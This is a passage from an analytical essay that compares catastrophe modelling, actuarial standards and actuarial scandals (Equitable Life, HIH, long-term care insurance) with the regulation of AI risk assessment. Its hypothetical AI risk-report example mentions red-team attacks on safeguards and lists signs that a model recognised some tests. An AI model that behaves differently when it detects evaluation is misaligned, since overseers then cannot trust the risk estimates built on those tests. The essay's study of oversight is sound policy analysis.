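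The commission's seats can also be hard to fill. In November 2025, five of the 12 were vacant, including those for the meteorologist, the statistician and the computer expert. The state's Chief Financial Officer appoints the members for all five. Without a meteorologist, a hurricane commission has to rely heavily on its Professional Team. A similar body for AI would need the same scarce independent experts that an exam board would need.

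The timetable would be a greater obstacle for AI. Firms had until 1 November 2026 to apply under the latest standards. The team will visit them between January and April 2027, and the Commission expects to vote between May and July. Acceptance lasts until November 2029. This schedule is reasonable for hurricanes, whose behavior changes little in two years. A commission that reviewed AI risk models could keep the live runs and the mixed team, but it would need to finish each review in weeks and repeat it whenever developers' systems changed enough to undermine the earlier estimate.

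### When the danger comes from an adversary

A hurricane's path doesn't depend on how well buildings are protected. If every homeowner in Miami fits storm shutters, the next storm will do less damage, but it will be no more likely to turn towards Tampa. Better defences therefore lower the losses in the event table without changing the rates.

Attackers respond to defences, so terrorists who see guards outside one building may choose another. Ransomware gangs made money by locking companies' files, and when companies learned to restore those files from backups, the gangs could also steal the data and threaten to publish it. A new defence can change both the rates and the losses in the table, and may lead to a kind of attack that the table doesn't include. Past frequencies are then less useful, because they describe what attackers did against earlier defences.

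Cyber insurance shows how much this affects the estimates. For *Behind the Firewall* (2024), the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter built a set of policies to represent the global cyber insurance market, with $16.6 billion in annual premiums. It then estimated the market's losses with the three longest-established commercial models, using settings that made them as comparable as possible.

| Model | 1-in-50-year loss | 1-in-200-year loss |
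|---|---|---|
| CyberCube | $24.9 billion | $45.6 billion |
| Guidewire Cyence | $9.3 billion | $24.1 billion |
| Moody's | $6.7 billion | $20.1 billion |

The highest estimate of the 200-year loss is 2.3 times the lowest, and for the 50-year loss the ratio is 3.7. CyberCube's model gives a 2% chance each year of a loss of at least $24.9 billion, more than four times the chance in either of the other two models, where it is below 0.5%. If CyberCube is right, an insurer that holds enough capital for a 200-year loss under one of the other models would be short about once every 50 years.

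Some regional results are further apart. For Asia and the Pacific, CyberCube's 50-year loss is 5.6 times Cyence's. Moody's model has the lowest worldwide figures but produces higher losses than Cyence's in that region, so the models can't be ranked consistently from highest to lowest estimates.

Guy Carpenter's *Refocusing the Lens* (2024) tested cyber models on a sample of 50,000 insured risks. The broker had expected the models to agree more closely on the largest losses, because a fairly small group of big companies accounts for most of them, but they agreed less closely. Guy Carpenter attributes the disagreement to a lack of catastrophic cyber claims. Insurers have plenty of experience with attacks on single companies but very little with an attack that hits thousands of them at once, so modellers rely heavily on expert judgement, and they disagree about what could cause such an event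 and how far it could spread.

Updates haven't clearly reduced the differences between the models, either. In the updates that the sample study examined, Cyence's modellers removed some of their most severe events because they wanted every extreme event to be plausible, and the model's losses fell considerably. CyberCube's modellers decided that the largest events would hit more companies than they had thought, and their model's extreme losses rose. In the broker's previous study of the global market, the 200-year loss ranged from $15.6 billion to $33.4 billion, a ratio of 2.1 (Carrier Management, 2023). A year later, the ratio was slightly larger. RMS (2019), a modelling firm now part of Moody's, had earlier taken part in a comparison at a London conference and reported no consensus on extreme cyber events.

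This uncertainty makes it more expensive for insurers to pass risk to investors. They can do so through catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose money if a specified disaster occurs. Pain (2024) reports in *Catalysing Cyber Risk Transfer to Capital Markets*, written for an association of insurance company chief executives, that the first buyers of cyber catastrophe bonds demanded higher returns than investors require for natural disasters. Pain argues that better models would help, but that uncertainty about future cyber catastrophes is intrinsic and will limit how much of the risk anyone will take on.

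Some actuaries doubt that anyone should put probabilities on disasters with little or no loss history. In Oursler's *'Interesting Times'*, an article for the American Academy of Actuaries, one actuary finds it hard, after the pandemic and with a changing climate, to maintain that probability distributions can represent future events. Another considers it virtually impossible to set probabilities for highly uncertain events that matter. They have a point, since a figure such as 0.5% can suggest knowledge that nobody has. But an insurer that sells cyber cover has to charge something for it. Any price implies a view about how often disasters will happen, and writing that probability down at least lets other people challenge it.

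The risk that people will misuse an AI model is much more like cyber risk than hurricane risk. Attackers can study a developer's safeguards and change their approach, and each new model may give them new abilities. Cyber modellers can study millions of policies and many smaller attacks, yet their estimates of extreme losses still differ by a factor of two to four. AI risk assessors have less evidence, so they will probably disagree by more. A regulator could find out how much by asking several of them to assess the same AI model separately, as the broker did with the cyber models. If one assessor's estimate were ten times another's, the regulator could ask both to identify the steps where they differ and a test that would help settle the disagreement.

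## Professional standards for models and for stating uncertainty

An actuary who buys a cyber or pandemic model usually can't check the science behind it, but may still have to sign off on the result. Professional standards set out what the actuary must do before signing. In the United States, the main standard for models is the Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 56* (ASOP 56), which applies to work done since October 2020. The Board's task forces worked on it for seven years and published four drafts, which drew 139 comment letters. Separate standards cover catastrophe models, data and communications.

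British actuaries follow *TAS 100* (2023), issued by the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which sets Britain's audit and actuarial standards. The International Actuarial Association's *International Standard of Actuarial Practice 1* (2018), or ISAP 1, is a template that becomes binding only when a national body adopts it. The New Zealand Society of Actuaries rewrote it for local use in its *General Actuarial Practice* (2025).

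### One model, from purpose to testing

A life insurer covers 500,000 people for $100,000 each and wants to know what a 1-in-200-year pandemic would cost. It buys a model from a firm of epidemiologists. The model predicts three extra deaths per 1,000 customers, which means 1,500 deaths and $150 million in claims. This example is invented except for the actuary's duties.

ASOP 56 requires the actuary to understand the model's intended purpose and to confirm that the model reasonably meets that purpose. If the epidemiologists built their model to forecast demand for hospital beds, it may predict illness well but do poorly at predicting deaths among people with life insurance.

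Under the Actuarial Standards Board's *ASOP No. 23, Data Quality* (2016), an actuary should normally review the insurer's data for questionable or inconsistent values. If 40,000 customers appear to have been born on 1 January 1900, a computer has probably filled in missing birth dates with a default, and the model will treat those customers as extremely old. The actuary can get the dates corrected, make an adjustment and disclose it, or widen the range of estimates. If the data are bad enough, the actuary should get other data, do only the part of the job that the data support, or decline the job. The review covers only the data's "obvious characteristics", and the actuary doesn't have to audit the data or determine whether anyone has falsified them.

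ASOP 56 points the actuary to the insurer's own experience as a basis for assumptions if it is relevant and reliable, and otherwise to wider experience, such as the industry's. This insurer has been through one pandemic at most, so the actuary will depend mainly on wider experience. The assumptions should also be consistent with one another. For example, a simulation may be inconsistent if it combines a completely unfamiliar virus with a vaccine in 100 days. The actuary should disclose any material inconsistency.

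Assumptions that look reasonable separately can produce an unreasonable result together. The actuary might cut expected deaths by 20% because customers are healthier than average, by another 20% because hospitals have improved, and by another 20% because more people can work from home. Together, these cuts reduce the estimate by 49%, from $150 million to about $77 million. Under ASOP 56, the actuary should check for this. TAS 100 requires a similar check, and British actuaries should also consider whether anyone has adjusted the assumptions "to reflect a desired outcome".

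The actuary must also test the model, but the Board leaves the choice of tests largely to the actuary's judgement. The actuary could make the simulated virus more infectious and see whether deaths rise as expected, run the model on the conditions of 1918 and compare the results with the actual deaths, or compare the model with another firm's. TAS 100 is stricter about alternatives, and requires an actuary making a material judgement to consider credible alternative models and assumptions. The actuary should also tell the reader what they were or why there were none.

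### Relying on experts in another field

American actuaries have had a standard for using models they are not expert in since the Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 38* (2000), then called "Using Models Outside the Actuary's Area of Expertise". The American Academy of Actuaries' casualty council asked for it because it was concerned about how actuaries were using catastrophe models. The current version, *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 38* (2021), covers catastrophe models in every area of actuarial work, including models of terrorism and pandemics. In Australia, the Actuaries Institute's *The Use of Catastrophe Model Results by Actuaries* (2015) accepts that most actuaries are not experts in catastrophe modelling and will usually have to rely on other people's work.

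ASOP 38 first requires the insurer's actuary to consider whether the people who built the model are experts in the right field, since someone who has only modelled diseases of cattle may know little about how people behave in a pandemic. The actuary also considers whether other experts have reviewed the model, whether they disagree about anything that could materially change the answer, and whether the model is certified under any industry or regulatory standard. A Florida home insurer can cite the state's hurricane commission, but the buyer of a pandemic model may find no equivalent. An independent epidemiologist can help with all of this, provided the actuary discloses how far they relied on that help.

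The actuary also needs a basic understanding of the model. They should know its main parts and how they fit together, but don't need to be able to write its equations. For example, they should know that one part simulates how often new viruses appear, another how they spread, and a third whom they kill. They should make a reasonable effort to find out whether the methods are generally accepted in the relevant fields, and should know how much independent testing the model has had.

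Even a good model may not suit a particular analysis. The actuary has to consider whether the historical data behind it represent the full range of outcomes that experts now consider reasonable. Data from influenza alone might not. The actuary must also keep up with major developments in the science, check that the model's output is reasonable and disclose any adjustment to it. For example, if the model produces an estimate of $150 million and the actuary adds 20% because that seems too low, the actuary has to say so in the report. The effort put into these checks should be in proportion to how much the model's output matters to the analysis.

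Under the Financial Reporting Council's *Technical Actuarial Guidance* (2024), an actuary who takes an assumption from a colleague's model without using the model must ensure that the assumption is appropriate, but isn't responsible for whether the model meets the standard. If the same rule applied to AI risk assessment, a statistician who combined estimates from a virologist and a security specialist would have to judge whether the estimates suited the calculation, but the virologist and the security specialist could each answer for their own model.

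ASOP 38 would need changes before AI risk assessors could use it. It doesn't apply to an actuary who only designs or builds a catastrophe model, but an AI risk assessor will often have to build one. It also excludes models of "operational risks" without defining the term. Insurers often use it for losses from failed systems or staff mistakes, so a developer could argue that the failure of its own safeguards was an operational risk. The more general ASOP 56 has neither exclusion.

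### What the actuary has to disclose

The Actuarial Standards Board's *ASOP No. 41, Actuarial Communications* (2010) requires a report to name the actuary responsible for it, and adding the employer's name doesn't reduce the actuary's responsibility. The actuary must describe the methods, assumptions and data clearly enough for another qualified actuary to judge whether the work is reasonable.

If the report doesn't say who chose an assumption, the actuary is responsible for it. Suppose the insurer's chief executive tells the actuary to assume that pandemics happen half as often as epidemiologists think. If this conflicts significantly with the actuary's judgement, the actuary must disclose the conflict, who set the assumption and why. An actuary who can't judge an assumption without a lot of extra work must disclose that too.

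ASOP 41 is weak on uncertainty. The actuary only has to "consider what cautions" to include, so a sentence warning that actual deaths may differ from the estimate could be enough. In the second draft of a revision, the Actuarial Standards Board's *Proposed Revision of Actuarial Standard of Practice (ASOP) No. 41*, the actuary should include a statement about possible uncertainty unless readers will be adequately informed without it, but doesn't have to give a range or a probability. Comments on a third draft closed on 1 June 2026, according to the Board's *ASB approves third exposure draft of proposed revision of ASOP No. 41*.

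Under TAS 100, a British actuary should also show how sensitive the result is to each material judgement, so readers would learn that three cuts of 20% reduce $150 million to $77 million. An actuary who discovers that a reader has misunderstood the report must correct the misunderstanding.

The Board's third draft also requires actuaries who aren't financially and organisationally independent to disclose any relevant relationship that isn't apparent. Three pension committees objected in the American Academy of Actuaries' *Comments on Third Exposure Draft of Proposed Revision of ASOP No. 41* (2026). They worried that an actuary at a large global firm might not know what another office was doing, and suggested limiting the duty to relationships the actuary knows about or could reasonably discover. Their concern is reasonable for an individual actuary, but a regulator could ask the firm to search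 its client list. Otherwise, an AI developer's outside assessor might not know that colleagues were selling security advice to the same developer.

### How far the standards bind

ISAP 1 and TAS 100 both distinguish "must" from "should". Under ISAP 1, an actuary can depart from a "must" only if it conflicts with the law or the professional code, but can depart from a "should" for other good reasons, provided they disclose the departure, the reason and the effect. In TAS 100, the "must" rules are compulsory and the "should" rules are expectations, so an actuary who materially departs from an expectation has to show how the work still meets the compulsory rule. Material work must also include a statement that it complies with TAS 100.

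The American standards use the word "should" for most duties. An actuary who departs materially from one can still comply by disclosing the nature, reason and effect of the departure. If the epidemiologists gave the insurer only three days' access to their model, the actuary might skip most of the tests and explain why. The reader would then know which tests were skipped, but the model would still be mostly untested.

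An actuary who ignores the standards can face discipline. A member of the Actuarial Board for Counseling and Discipline, which handles complaints about American actuaries, has warned that mishandling parts of ASOP 41 could lead to disciplinary action.

A critic could fairly object that these rules govern the actuary's process more than the accuracy of the estimate. Three actuaries could each use a different cyber model from Guy Carpenter's comparison, follow every rule, and still report 200-year losses that differ by a factor of more than two. Those estimates can't all be close to the truth. Thorough documentation may also make a bad estimate more persuasive.

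The usual reply is that nobody can write the right answer into a rule in advance. A rule written in 1991, the year before Hurricane Andrew, might well have adopted the industry's $7 billion ceiling on hurricane losses. It would have been more useful to require actuaries to ask whether past storms represented everything that could reasonably happen, as ASOP 38 now does. In an appendix to ASOP 56, the Actuarial Standards Board warns that actual results can differ significantly from even a careful model's output.

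Many actuaries also want room for judgement. In Actuarial Post's *Reply to consultation on Technical Actuarial Standard 100*, pensions advisers said the previous TAS 100 had succeeded because it was concise and relied on judgement, and they worried that the FRC was moving away from this. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries' *IFoA response to FRC consultation* objected to a new principle on identifying risks because there was "nothing inherently actuarial" about it, but the FRC kept the principle.

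The reply is a sound objection to a rule that prescribes the answer, but not to one that requires actuaries to compare their estimates with results. ASOP 56 lists comparison with past results only among the checks that an actuary "may" use. The Board could make it compulsory wherever results arrive soon enough to be useful. For AI, such a rule would cover estimates of how often attackers get past a safeguard, but not estimates of how often pandemics start, because those results would arrive too late.

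### How actuaries handle their own AI models

Actuaries now use AI in their own work, which tests whether rules based on judgement work for new methods. *The use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in UK actuarial work* (2023), written for the FRC by Davies, Kinshuck and Paterson of the Government Actuary's Department, drew on a survey of 104 people and 20 interviews with 37 people in the first half of 2023.

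Respondents rated their use of AI and machine learning from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extensively). The average was 2.1, ranging from 1.1 in pensions to 2.5 in general insurance and 2.7 outside the traditional fields. Their plans to increase their use averaged 3.6 on a similar scale. The researchers mainly sought out actuaries who already used AI, so the average for the whole profession was probably lower than 2.1. These figures are also more than three years old. Nobody mentioned ChatGPT in the survey from January to April, but almost everyone discussed it in the interviews from March to June.

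Most participants said their organisations hadn't changed their formal rules for checking models, although reviewers often paid more attention to whether anyone could explain the results. A few organisations required more senior approval and fuller documentation. People who could review AI work were scarce, and participants often gave low priority to whether others could reproduce the results. Participants also told Davies and colleagues that large language models' mistakes were rare but very hard to predict. That makes it difficult to decide which outputs a person needs to check.

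In *FRC publishes updated actuarial guidance on the use of AI* (2024), the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) announced guidance on how its existing standard, TAS 100, applies to AI. Actuaries who can't understand an AI model directly can use other analysis to work out how it produced a result. If they still can't understand it, the FRC warns that they may be unable to comply with TAS 100 and may need to reconsider using the model. If a model updates itself, they may also have to update its documentation as it changes.

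The International Actuarial Association's *IAA Papers to Support Responsible AI in Actuarial Practice* announced three papers, including one on governance that covers risks from data, modelling and the use of AI systems after deployment. The association's *Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2025) opens with a notice that it sets no requirements, even where its wording might suggest otherwise, so nobody can discipline actuaries for departing from it.

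The FRC's rule on understanding would still allow someone to assess an AI model whose inner workings nobody fully understands, because that model is the thing under study. The assessor needs to understand the method for estimating its risk. But if the assessor uses a second AI model to grade 10,000 test answers, the second model is part of the method, and the assessor would need to know when its grades are likely to be wrong. One way to find out might be to have people grade a sample of the same answers.

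### A developer's risk report, item by item

A hypothetical report shows what ASOPs 41 and 56 would add to an AI developer's own risk assessment. The developer multiplies the three probabilities from the earlier weapon example and estimates a 1-in-1,000 chance each year that its new model will help someone build a weapon capable of mass killing.

The 2% chance that a capable group tries comes from five security experts. The 25% chance that it gets past the safeguards comes from professional testers who spent 400 hours attacking them. The 20% chance that the model's help makes the difference comes from a trial in which people with little biology training attempted laboratory planning tasks with and without the model, and a second AI model graded their answers. Testing ended on 3 March, and the developer gave the model web search on 12 March and published the report on 20 March.

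| Disclosure | What the developer published | What it would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible person (41) | The company's name | The name of the assessor |
| Qualifications (41) | Nothing | A statement that the assessor is qualified, once rules for this exist |
| Purpose and intended users (41, 56) | The report supports the release decision | Whether the regulator may also rely on it |
| Methods, assumptions and data (41) | The three steps and their sources | How 400 hours of attacks led to a figure of 25% |
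| Inconsistent assumptions (56) | Nothing | The testers were experts, but the people in the trial were novices |
| Unreasonable combined result (56) | Nothing | Any material distortion that this causes in the 1-in-1,000 figure |
| Limitations and weaknesses (56) | The testers had only 400 hours | Signs that the model recognised some tests |
| Cautions about uncertainty (41) | "Considerable uncertainty remains" | Possibly nothing |
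| Limits on use (41) | Nothing | The figure excludes cyberattacks and loss of control |
| Conflicts of interest (41) | Nothing | The assessor's shares in the developer |
| Reliance on experts and outside information (41, 56) | The names of the five experts | How far the assessor relied on them and checked their figure |
| Reliance on other people's models (56) | Nothing | Another company built the AI model that graded the trial |
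| Information date and later events (41) | Testing ended on 3 March | The developer added web search on 12 March |
| Documents that make up the report (41) | One document | Nothing |

The inconsistency between experts and novices could change the estimate a great deal. Experts in biology might also have a 25% chance of getting past the safeguards but need the model's help to succeed only 5% of the time, which gives a yearly chance of 1 in 4,000. Novices might need the help as much as the trial suggests but get past the safeguards only 5% of the time, which gives 1 in 5,000. The published 1 in 1,000 fits a group that is very good at manipulating AI models but knows little biology. Such groups may exist, but readers should know that the estimate describes them.

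The table's weakest entry is on uncertainty. The statement "considerable uncertainty remains" might satisfy ASOP 41, even for the earlier example, where the range ran from 1 in 37 to 1 in 27,000. A standard for AI risk assessors should require them to state the range and identify the step that contributes most to it.

Neither American standard requires an actuary to disclose confidential information. A developer would have good reason to withhold which questions about pathogens got past its safeguards, but it could also hide an embarrassing result by calling it a trade secret. The regulator would therefore need access to the full version, just as insurance regulators can get the confidential report behind an actuary's opinion.

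ASOP 23 also gives too little protection when the developer supplies almost all the evidence. If an engineer deleted the 30 worst test results before handing over the log, an assessor could review the remaining data, find nothing odd and still comply with the standard. An insurer can falsify its records too, but customers whose claims go unpaid will eventually complain. People outside the developer may never learn about a deleted test, so the assessor should take the original log directly from the testing system and rerun a random sample of the tests.

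## Failures of appointed actuaries and how the profession is policed

Equitable Life, the society that employed the first Actuary, closed to new business in December 2000 after losing a court case over pension guarantees. Its actuaries had known since the early 1980s that falling interest rates could make those guarantees expensive. For six years its appointed actuary was also its chief executive, so the board relied mainly on the chief executive for warnings about the management.

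### Equitable Life

From the 1950s until 1988 the society sold pensions with a guaranteed annuity rate, which fixed the minimum yearly income a customer would get for each pound of savings at retirement. It also added bonuses to the savings. Some were guaranteed once the society had declared them, but the directors could change the final bonus until they paid it.

The Equitable Life Inquiry's *Annuity Guarantees and the Hyman Case* reproduces an example that Christopher Headdon, then the appointed actuary, sent to directors in September 1998. A customer has £100,000, of which £20,000 is final bonus, and a guaranteed annuity rate of 10% when the market rate is 9%. The customer might expect 10% of £100,000, or £10,000 a year. Instead, the society cuts the final bonus to £10,000 and pays 10% of the remaining £90,000. This comes to £9,000 a year, the same as a customer without a guarantee would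 receive at the market rate.

The society's actuaries thought this was fair, because otherwise customers without guarantees would have to pay for those who had them. The inquiry concluded that they had devised the policy by 1983. It found no record that the board saw the policy before December 1993, when directors approved it as part of a note attached to a paper on bonus rates. In November 1993 a more junior actuary, Andrew Soundy, had warned that customers might think the approach underhand. He proposed that only customers with guarantees should bear the extra cost, but did not persuade his two seniors, Headdon and the chief executive, Roy Ranson. Headdon wrote that month of "quite a fine balance to strike between being open and not drawing attention" to the guarantees.

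Ranson had been appointed actuary since 1982 and held both jobs from 1991 to 1997. The government later asked a judge, Lord Penrose, to investigate. The Treasury minister Ruth Kelly told MPs that Penrose had found Ranson did not tell the board about the risks to customers without guarantees (Hansard, 2004). The non-executive directors relied on him so completely for actuarial information that they had almost no influence over that side of the business.

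British regulators could have prevented this. In June 1991 they approved Ranson as chief executive without insisting that he give up the actuary's post, according to *Findings of fact*, Insurance Regulation & Accounting's summary of a later investigation by the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman. The Ombudsman concluded that this decision left the regulators unable to rely on the appointed actuary as a whistle-blower. Canada's bar on chief executives holding the post would have ruled out this arrangement.

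Barring the appointed actuary from also being chief executive would not have been enough. By September 1998 Ranson had retired, and the appointed actuary, Headdon, was not chief executive. Headdon told the directors that honouring the guarantees in full might cost up to about £1.5 billion, and that he expected to reserve about £100 million, the likely cost of carrying on as before. The society's executives had already concluded that paying in full was untenable, partly because of its effect on the society's solvency.

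So the board was told that losing could cost £1.5 billion, but the reserve was based on the assumption that the society would win any legal challenge. If the chance of losing had been only 1 in 5, the expected cost would have been £380 million (0.2 × £1.5 billion + 0.8 × £100 million), and a sensible board would have cared more about the £1.5 billion than about the average. Existing methods were enough to show this if someone had been willing to put a probability on being wrong about the law.

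In 1999 the society bought reinsurance that officially provided £800 million of cover for the guarantees. According to Professional Adviser's *FSA bans former Equitable Life CEO*, a side letter allowed the cover to be cancelled once claims reached £100 million if the society and the reinsurer failed to renegotiate. Headdon did not disclose the full terms to the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which later barred him from significant management roles for six years. Penrose found that the FSA would have given the society less credit for the contract if it had seen the letter.

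The society paid for a test case, which it won in the High Court but lost on appeal. In July 2000 the House of Lords ruled that the directors had no discretion to pay a lower bonus to customers who used their guarantees (Geneva Association, 2016). The ruling left the society with a liability of £1.5 billion, according to the official summary of the *Report of the Equitable Life Inquiry* (Penrose, 2004).

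Penrose noted that a fund of £32 billion should have been able to absorb that. Equitable Life couldn't because it had spent years declaring bonuses that its investments had not earned. He calculated that by the end of 2000, customers whose policies had matured had received £1.8 billion more than their fair share. The society cut the value of the remaining policies in July 2001, and the government eventually set aside about £1.5 billion for compensation.

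Headdon blamed the court. In Accountancy Age's *Former Equitable CEO slams Penrose*, he maintains that the Lords found a guarantee no one had previously thought was there. Few people would have predicted the ruling with confidence, since the High Court had agreed with the society. But Soundy had questioned the practice in 1993, a colleague had listed a court case among the risks in April 1998, and the society's solicitors had given tentative warnings. An appointed actuary is supposed to prepare a company for outcomes like this ruling.

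### HIH and pressure from clients

HIH, Australia's second-largest general insurer, collapsed in March 2001. It had no appointed actuary, because Australian law then required one only for life insurers (Actuaries Institute, *The HIH Royal Commission*, 2018), but it did pay consulting actuaries to estimate its reserves. The case therefore tests actuarial advice given without the legal role that usually accompanies it.

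The board relied on the consultants' figures. Allan, in *The HIH Collapse*, quotes the Royal Commission's finding that nobody ever put the actuaries' reports, or even a summary, before a meeting of the board or its audit committee. Nobody invited an actuary to answer questions either. Neville Owen, who led the Commission, was still amazed by this in 2018, when he told a seminar that directors had discussed only the results (Actuaries Digital, *Moral certainty and the Financial Services Royal Commission*, 2018).

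The auditor, Arthur Andersen, mostly worked from extracts that gave little detail of the actuary's methods, and hired no expert to examine them. Australian rules also did not require a safety margin above the estimate.

HIH's principal actuary, David Slee, was an outside consultant, but a conference report in AILA's *Conference issue 2014* (2014) describes him as "almost an employee", with 70% of his work coming from HIH. He therefore depended on HIH for much of his income. A regulator could limit how much of an AI risk assessor's income comes from one client, but the limit would have to be high because there are so few frontier AI developers.

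Low reserves also hid that HIH was charging too little. The Australian Treasury's *Aftermath of the HIH collapse* describes a spiral in which the company used current premiums to pay claims on old policies it had underpriced. It also bought businesses without checking what they owed. When HIH bought back a Californian insurer it had sold in 1994, it didn't assess whether the reserves were adequate, according to PropertyCasualty360's *HIH Debacle* (2003). HIH later paid A$295 million for FAI, a rival in serious financial trouble, and wrote off all of it.

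Allianz made the release of money to HIH depend on an actuary's finding, which HIH's own directors had never done. In January 2001 HIH put much of its business into a joint venture with Allianz, which held the premiums in trust. HIH could take its share of any surplus only after an actuary had confirmed that the trust held more than its reserves required. The first assessment was due in May, according to the Australian Treasury's *The rise and fall of HIH Insurance Group*, but HIH collapsed in March, before it could take any surplus.

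Liquidators estimated the shortfall at A$3.6 billion to A$5.3 billion. Sick and disabled customers stopped receiving their income payments. In Queensland alone, people injured in car accidents waited for operations and other treatment worth A$190 million. Almost A$2 billion of building work stopped while builders looked for new cover.

The profession proposed that general insurers have a statutory actuary who reports formally to the board, and the government adopted both ideas. The number of actuaries in Australian general insurance rose from under 100 to almost 1,000 by 2018. CPS 320, which includes rules on access to the board, is the current version of that reform.

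Management may also press an actuary to change the wording of a report. The building company James Hardie hired the actuarial firm Trowbridge to estimate the cost of claims from people made ill by its asbestos products. The NSW Government's *Special Commission of Inquiry into the Medical Research and Compensation Foundation* (2023) describes a draft from 2000 in which Trowbridge called it "plausible" that the cost could be up to 50% higher. A James Hardie executive asked the actuaries to omit this, and to test claims inflation at 3% above general inflation instead of 4%. Trowbridge refused to change the 4%.

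That was the right answer, but the report used the 4% only in a test of what might go wrong. One of the firm's actuaries had apparently told James Hardie earlier that 4% was his best estimate. If so, the main figure left out something he expected to happen. The more important choice was where in the report to put the number, and a reader looking only for a brave refusal would have missed it.

### Long-term care and the error that everyone shared

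American long-term care insurance pays for care in nursing homes and at home. People typically buy it in middle age and claim, if at all, in their eighties, so the insurer has to set a premium decades before it learns the cost. When companies began selling these policies widely in the 1980s and 1990s, they had almost no experience with them, so actuaries borrowed assumptions from other kinds of insurance.

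One of the borrowed assumptions was how many customers would stop paying. When a customer drops a policy after 15 years, the insurer keeps the premiums and never pays a claim. Many insurers expected about 5% of customers to drop their policies each year, but people who had bought cover against dementia kept it, and the true rate was nearer 1%.

Ignoring deaths, 1,000 customers would shrink to about 358 after 20 years at the first rate and about 818 at the second, leaving the insurer with more than twice as many people to cover. It would also have earned less on their premiums because interest rates fell. To have $100,000 in 20 years, it must set aside about $26,000 today if it earns 7% a year and about $46,000 if it earns 4%. Together, the two errors mean the insurer needs about four times as much money, even if it correctly estimates how long people live with dementia.

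Penn Treaty, a Pennsylvania company that sold almost only long-term care insurance, went into court-supervised rehabilitation in 2009. A court ordered its liquidation in March 2017, when it had about 76,000 policyholders and a shortfall of billions of dollars. State guaranty associations took over the benefits, up to each state's limits, and charged other insurers for the cost.

General Electric stopped taking on new long-term care business in 2006 but still reinsured policies that other companies had sold. In January 2018 it announced an after-tax charge of $6.2 billion and said it would add $15 billion to its insurance reserves over seven years. Its annual tests had shown no deficiency the year before. Management may have contributed to that result. In 2020 the company paid $200 million to settle charges by the Securities and Exchange Commission, without admitting them. The Commission alleged,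 among other things, that the company had not told investors it was lowering its forecasts of distant claims while current claims were rising.

Even so, many insurers besides Penn Treaty and General Electric had trouble with these policies. Large, well-run insurers raised premiums steeply on existing customers or stopped selling the policies, and most of the companies that once offered this cover have left the market. They employed different actuaries, working under different managers. An independent consultant in place of any one of those actuaries would probably have set much the same premium, because the consultant would have used the same assumptions.

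Credibility theory makes this worse, because it moves the estimates of insurers with few claims of their own towards the industry's rate. If that rate is wrong, they all make the same mistake, and their agreement looks like evidence that the rate is right.

This failure should worry an AI regulator most. Suppose five assessors, none of whom owns shares in a developer, each estimate how much a model would help a novice make a weapon, and all five rely on the same kind of laboratory trial. If such trials understate the help by a factor of ten, so will all five estimates, and a board that sees five similar numbers will feel safer than if it saw only one. Rules on pay, dismissal and conflicts of interest do not prevent this kind of shared error.

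Early evidence can show that an assumption is wrong. An insurer with 10,000 long-term care customers that assumed 5% would leave each year would expect to lose about 1,430 of them in three years. If only 1% left each year, it would lose about 300. The insurer could see the error long before those customers reached their eighties, although it would still need permission from state regulators to raise premiums. An AI risk assessor could name the assumptions that matter most and say what observation within the next few months would contradict each one. A regulator could also pay a separate team to look for errors in the assumptions that all the assessors share, and reward it for finding them rather than for producing another estimate.

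### How accurate are reserves?

Three disasters are weak evidence of how actuaries do their ordinary work. The schedules that American insurers file are a better source, because researchers can use them to compare an original reserve with the revised figure several years later.

These studies find that the errors are partly predictable from what managers want. Kathy Petroni's 1992 article *Optimistic Reporting in the Property-Casualty Insurance Industry* found that financially weak insurers understated their reserves relative to other insurers. William Beaver, Maureen McNichols and Karen Nelson reported in 2003 that companies with small profits also understated reserves compared with companies that had small losses, which suggests that some of them avoided a loss by lowering their estimates. The most profitable companies tended to overstate reserves, which can reduce a tax bill and gives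 managers a surplus to release in a bad year. These errors can offset each other, so the industry's average could look accurate even if many companies' reserves were not.

Outside actuaries seem to help in some circumstances. Jennifer Gaver and Jeffrey Paterson found in 2001 that weak insurers' understatement of reserves largely disappeared when both the auditor and the actuary came from one of the six biggest accounting firms. But a weak insurer that intends to keep its reserves low may avoid a demanding firm, in which case the firm's presence is a sign of honest management more than a cause of it. The study also compared large firms with everyone else, so it doesn't settle whether a consultant does better than an employee.

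Insurers also tend to misjudge their reserves at the same time. American companies had to add large sums to their reserves for policies sold in the late 1990s, and in 2003 the rating agency Standard & Poor's published a report titled *Insurance Actuaries: A Crisis of Credibility*. From about 2006, the industry's total reserves proved too high for many years in a row. The errors in thousands of separately signed opinions did not cancel out, because the actuaries were looking at the same courts, inflation and recent past.

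### Who polices the actuaries

Penrose criticised the British actuarial profession as well as the company. He found that the profession had resisted firm rules and left matters to the judgement of each appointed actuary. On the day his report came out, the government announced a review of the profession, led by the economist Sir Derek Morris.

The *Morris Review of the Actuarial Profession* (Morris, 2005) found professional standards that were weak, ambiguous or too limited, and people thought commercial interests had influenced them. Nobody actively checked whether members followed the standards. Many clients admitted that they did not scrutinise the advice they received or have anyone review it, and in any year they put fewer than 10% of contracts out to tender. They found the work too technical to judge and trusted the person who did it.

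Morris thought that leaving the profession to regulate itself would not restore public confidence, while a statutory regulator just for actuaries seemed excessive for about 4,500 practising members. He instead recommended that the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which already oversaw accountants, set actuaries' technical standards and oversee how the profession handled education, ethics and discipline. The FRC's oversight board took up this role in April 2006, according to the Professional Oversight Board's *The Actuarial Profession’s progress in implementing the recommendations made to it* (2006).

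The FRC still sets the technical standards, including TAS 100, and can investigate actuaries in cases that raise serious public concern. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries handles other cases. The FRC has overseen actuaries by agreement with the profession, not under a statute like the one that governs auditors. The arrangement has lasted because both sides wanted it to, but a government that expected AI developers or their assessors to resist oversight would be unwise to depend on their consent.

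Morris's argument about size applies more strongly to AI risk assessors. Their profession might have only a few hundred members at first, and a regulator devoted to them would struggle to find staff who had not worked with the people they were judging. Putting that regulator inside a larger body would at least give it investigators and lawyers.

Discipline in the Equitable Life case was severe for one man and very slow. A tribunal expelled Ranson from the Institute of Actuaries in March 2007, ten years after he had retired. *Is the end in sight for Equitable Lifers* (Farrow, 2007) reports that he was only the third member expelled in two decades. The tribunal found no evidence that the society had done any proper financial analysis to support the picture of strength he gave. It also admonished Headdon and Alan Nash, the chief executive from 1997 to 2000. It dismissed a charge that Headdon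 had failed to blow the whistle, and imposed no fines.

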